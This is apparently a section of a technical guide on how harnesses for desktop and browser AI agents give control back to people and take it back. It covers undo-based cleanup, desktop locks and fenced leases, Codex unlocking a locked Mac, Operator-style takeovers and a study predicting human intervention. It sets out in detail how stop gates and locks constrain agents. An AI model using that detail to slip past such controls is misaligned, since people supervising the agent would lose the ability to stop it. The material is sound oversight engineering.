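Before it gives the desktop back, the harness should do the following:

- Release every key and mouse button that the agent still holds down.
- Bring back the windows it hid, and leave hidden the ones Maria had hidden herself.
- Return the focus to the window that had it before, if the agent still has it.
- Put back Maria's earlier clipboard contents, if the agent's text is still there.
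- Remove overlays, including extra cursors and any full-screen window that could block clicks.
- End temporary grants, such as permission to use the clipboard for this task.

The conditions matter because Maria may have changed the focus or the clipboard herself since the turn began. If she has clicked from her email into her calendar, restoring the old focus would interrupt her. Windows and macOS both keep a counter that changes whenever the clipboard's contents do. A harness can record the counter after the agent copies something and restore Maria's text only if the counter hasn't changed.

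OpenAI's sample code for Linux desktops releases the mouse button after a drag even if one of the movements fails. This keeps the button from staying pressed, but it also drops whatever the agent was dragging. In many apps, pressing Esc before the release cancels the drag, so it is safer for a harness to try that first.

Even a clean return of control doesn't undo the agent's work. If Maria stops the agent after it has changed three of five invoices, she gets back a usable desktop, but those three invoices stay changed. The harness should list them for her.

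### One cleanup for success, error and stop

Developers sometimes write the cleanup at the end of the normal path, where an error or a stop can skip it. A safer structure records how to reverse each change and runs those steps however the turn ends:

```
undo = []                          # steps that reverse each change
try:
    take_desktop_lock(undo)        # each helper records its undo step first
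    grant_temporary_access(undo)
    hide_other_windows(undo)
    show_overlay(undo)
    while task_unfinished() and not stop_pressed():
        perform_next_action(undo)
finally:                           # runs on success, error and stop
    close_input_gate()             # blocks further input from the agent
    for step in reversed(undo):    # newest change first, lock last
        try:
            step()
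        except Error:
            tell_person(step)      # then continue with the rest
```

The gate closes first so that a late click can't disturb the cleanup. Because the gate is closed, the cleanup needs a separate route for releasing held keys. It undoes the setup steps in reverse order, releasing the lock last so that another agent can't start on a half-restored desktop. Each step handles its own errors, so a failure to restore a window doesn't also leave the Shift key held down.

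Each helper records its undo step before it makes the change. If it recorded the step afterwards, an error in between could leave a window hidden with no undo step. Because the step is recorded first, it may run when the change never happened, and it must be harmless in that case. For example, the step that removes the lock must first check that this session owns it.

OpenAI's Python samples use the same kind of `finally` block to close the browser. But the block doesn't run if the operating system kills the process or the power fails, and may never run if the process hangs. For those cases, the harness can also save the undo list to disk, where a small separate program can read it and carry out the remaining steps.

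### Crashed and hung processes

If a Claude Code session crashes while holding the desktop lock, Claude releases the lock once it detects that the session's process is no longer running, according to Anthropic. The user doesn't have to find and delete the lock file.

Checking whether the owner is still running is simple because the operating system keeps a list of running processes. But a hung process, such as one waiting for a reply that will never come or repeating the same loop, is still on that list. Another Claude session can't distinguish it from a working owner, so that session gets an error until Tom ends the hung process by hand. BlockInput has the same problem with hung processes.

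Freeing the lock also doesn't unhide the apps that Claude Code hid. Anthropic says Claude Code restores them when a turn finishes or is stopped, but doesn't mention crashes. After a crash, Tom may have to bring his windows back himself.

### Locks that expire

A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. Suppose session A has a 10-second lease and renews it every 3 seconds. If A hangs, it stops renewing and loses the lock 7 to 10 seconds later, depending on when it last renewed. The lock expires without anyone having to work out whether A has crashed, hung or gone to sleep.

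But a hung process can wake up again:

1. At 12:00:00, A renews its lease. A second later, it hangs just before a click.
2. At 12:00:10, the lease expires.
3. At 12:00:11, session B takes over the desktop and opens Maria's accounts.
4. At 12:00:15, A recovers and sends its click, which lands in the accounts.

The lease has to be checked where the input is delivered. If agent A checked its own lease before clicking, it might hang between the check and the click, and the lease could expire in the meantime. One solution is to number the leases. If agent A has lease 41 and agent B has the newer lease 42, the gate that passes input to the operating system rejects everything marked 41. Engineers call such a number a fencing token.

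Lease numbers work only if every agent sends its input through the same gate. SendInput doesn't check lease numbers, so a program that calls it directly bypasses the gate. On a single computer, it may be simpler to end agent A's process and confirm that it has exited before giving agent B the lease.

OpenAI's sample code for running model-written programs illustrates the same danger. The sample waits up to 30 seconds for a program to finish, but OpenAI warns that this limit applies only to the wait. The program can keep clicking after the harness stops waiting. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce the time limit where the program runs and to stop any code that exceeds it.

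The part of the harness that does the work should also renew the lease. If a separate timer renews it, the timer can keep running while the rest of the harness is stuck, so the lease never expires. The harness also has to renew the lease while it waits for the model, up to some limit, because a slow reply can take longer than 10 seconds. When a lease does expire, the separate cleanup program should run before anyone else gets the desktop, since A may have left a key pressed.

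### Codex on a locked Mac

On 21 May 2026, OpenAI announced that Codex could use apps on a locked Mac (MacRumors, *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked*, 2026). Until then, people who sent Codex tasks from a phone had to leave their Mac unlocked at home, which heise calls insecure.

When the owner turns the feature on, Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a component that macOS consults when it decides whether to unlock. According to OpenAI, Codex checks before each temporary unlock that the request belongs to an active, trusted turn. If it doesn't, Codex denies the unlock and asks for a manual one. Each authorization lasts briefly and applies to a single unlock attempt, and other apps can't use it to unlock the Mac.

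According to MacRumors, OpenAI posted a picture of a locked Mac with an overlay that reads "Codex is Using Your Mac" and includes an instruction to press any key or click to unlock. The wording is a little misleading, because a key press or click makes Codex lock the Mac again, and the person presumably then has to log in as usual.

If someone touches the mouse and the Mac locks, Codex won't unlock it automatically again until someone has unlocked it by hand. A cleaner who bumps the mouse in the morning can therefore end the agent's work for the day if the user is away and nobody else has the password. This seems acceptable, because the software can't distinguish a cleaner from a thief. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to an action that the lock interrupts, so the user should check for half-filled forms on returning.

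### Takeover without screenshots

People often take over because the agent has reached a step they would rather do themselves, such as entering a password. Operator, the browser agent OpenAI launched in January 2025, asked the person to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep automated programs out). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator didn't collect or screenshot what the person entered while they were in control.

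The rule kept Maria's password from the model, but once she had logged in and returned control, Operator could use her account.

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, people could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop it at any point. The agent took no screenshots during a takeover. When the person handed back control, it tried to continue where it had left off, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the person again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

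By September 2026, OpenAI had also withdrawn ChatGPT agent and was directing people to ChatGPT Work. In July 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser accepted no passwords, sign-ins or payments. If a website required any of these, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could give the person the page to look at, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. This protects passwords better than Operator's rule did, but it means Maria can't log in and then let the agent continue.

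OpenAI is less strict with developers who build their own agents. As of November 2026, it requires the person to take over only for the last step of changing a password and for getting past safety barriers such as a browser's security warning. The agent may solve a CAPTCHA if it asks first, and it may log in to a site without asking again if the person's original request allowed it.

A rule like Operator's is harder to apply on Maria's own desktop. The harness has to stop not only taking screenshots but also reading the accessibility tree and the clipboard. The first screenshot after the handback can also show a card number left in the form. The harness should therefore resume only when Maria tells it to, and remind her to clear anything private first.

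In OpenWork's Mac app, the "Take over" button pauses the agent's input, "Continue" hands control back to the agent, and "Stop" ends the task, according to *Use desktop apps*. This guide doesn't describe approvals for individual windows, but the OpenWork guide that covers 15-minute grants does, so the two may cover different versions.

Takeover can fail too. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Operator "Take Control" not working*, people reported that they couldn't click after taking control of Operator's browser. One person had the problem in both Chrome and Safari and found errors about a data channel that hadn't opened. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, so the person's clicks had to travel over a connection. A Cloud PC has the same weakness, so its stop control should use a separate connection from the person's clicks.

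### Returning control to the agent

Suppose Maria's agent has copied 12 of 30 invoices into a spreadsheet when she takes over. She corrects the fifth, adds the thirteenth herself and sorts the rows by date. If the agent continues from its last screenshot, it will enter the thirteenth invoice again, probably in the wrong row.

When a person takes over and then hands control back, the agent has to look at the screen before it does anything else. OpenAI tells developers to give the model a current screenshot whenever the state of the interface is unknown, which it nearly always is after a takeover. A screenshot may not show everything the person changed. In a spreadsheet, they could have edited a row that is out of view, so the agent should read the cells again.

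According to Zhou and colleagues, OpenGCUA keeps the program's variables, the task record and its links to particular windows or tabs while it waits for the user's answer. If a link is reset or now points to a different window, the harness discards the references to buttons and fields that the agent had collected there. Otherwise, the agent could try to press "Save" in one document and press a button in another instead.

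OpenAI notes that the desktop's state is separate from the state of the conversation with the model. A developer can continue the conversation after a pause, but this doesn't restore a closed browser, a login or a program's variables. The desktop can also remain intact when the model no longer has a record of its actions. OpenAI therefore requires the harness, at least after the person has declined an action, to report which actions ran and which didn't before the model continues.

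For Maria's invoices, the harness should keep her original request, any later corrections, the list of finished invoices and the identity of the spreadsheet window. It should discard old click positions and any actions left over from an interrupted batch. An approval should remain valid only if the details are unchanged. If she approved a payment of €1,450 and then corrected the amount to €1,540, the agent has to ask again.

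The harness shouldn't treat every difference it finds when the user hands back control as a mistake for the agent to fix. Without a note that the user was in control, the model might mistake rows the user had sorted for an error and restore their old order.

### When people step in and whether they hand back

The most detailed data on takeovers comes from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, February 2026). In the study, 20 people aged 20 to 30 each did 20 tasks with CowPilot, a Chrome extension. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. The agent, which used GPT-4o, highlighted each action before carrying it out, and people could pause it or take over at any time.

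The 400 recorded tasks contain 2,748 agent steps. The paper also reports 1,476 human steps, but its averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per chosen task imply only about 500. On the standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24.

People stepped in to correct mistakes, break the agent out of a loop, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and handle things the agent had trouble with, such as dropdown menus. Some took over early to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

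Guo and colleagues define each person's handback rate as

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions

If Maria steps in ten times and the agent acts again after seven of them, her rate is 70%. The paper gives no overall rate. It sorts the participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they stepped in, and by whether they handed back:

- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves. Their handback rate was low.
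- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and alternated with the agent. Their rate was medium.
- "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and had a high rate.
- "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in.

A low handback rate may not mean that people distrusted the agent. If someone lets the agent fill in a form and then presses "Submit" themselves, the study counts that as no handback, even though the agent had nothing left to do. The four groups are also small, since the study had only 20 people. Still, the differences between them suggest that a harness shouldn't assume every takeover is temporary. After a takeover, it should wait for an explicit "Continue" before the agent resumes.

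Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict when a person will step in. At each step, the model received the screen, the history and the agent's proposed action, and chose whether to ask the user or continue. The test set had 251 steps and excluded the hands-off group. The published rates imply that people stepped in at 37 of those steps.

The best model, a version of Google's Gemma trained on the study's data, had 85.3% accuracy in predicting whether the person would intervene at each step. A rule that always predicts "no intervention" gets the same score because people rarely stepped in. The trained model found 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, found 16 but raised 59 false alarms.

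The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is the trained models' gain, in percentage points, over their own untrained versions. Untrained Gemma was right at only 23.9% of steps, mostly because it would have asked the user at nearly every step, so much of the gain came from learning not to ask. The paper also uses a timing score from 0 to 1, which penalises false alarms more heavily the earlier they come. Trained Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293, a negligible difference given only 37 interventions.

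In a follow-up, 16 people used PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asked for help only when a trained model predicted an intervention. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and Guo and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to a version, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The ratings also don't show whether people caught more mistakes.

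A predictor that misses 29 of 37 interventions is too unreliable to determine when Maria gets control, even though people may well prefer an agent that interrupts them less. The agent can use it to pick extra moments to ask her, as long as she can still take over at any other time. The models are old by now, and newer ones may predict better.
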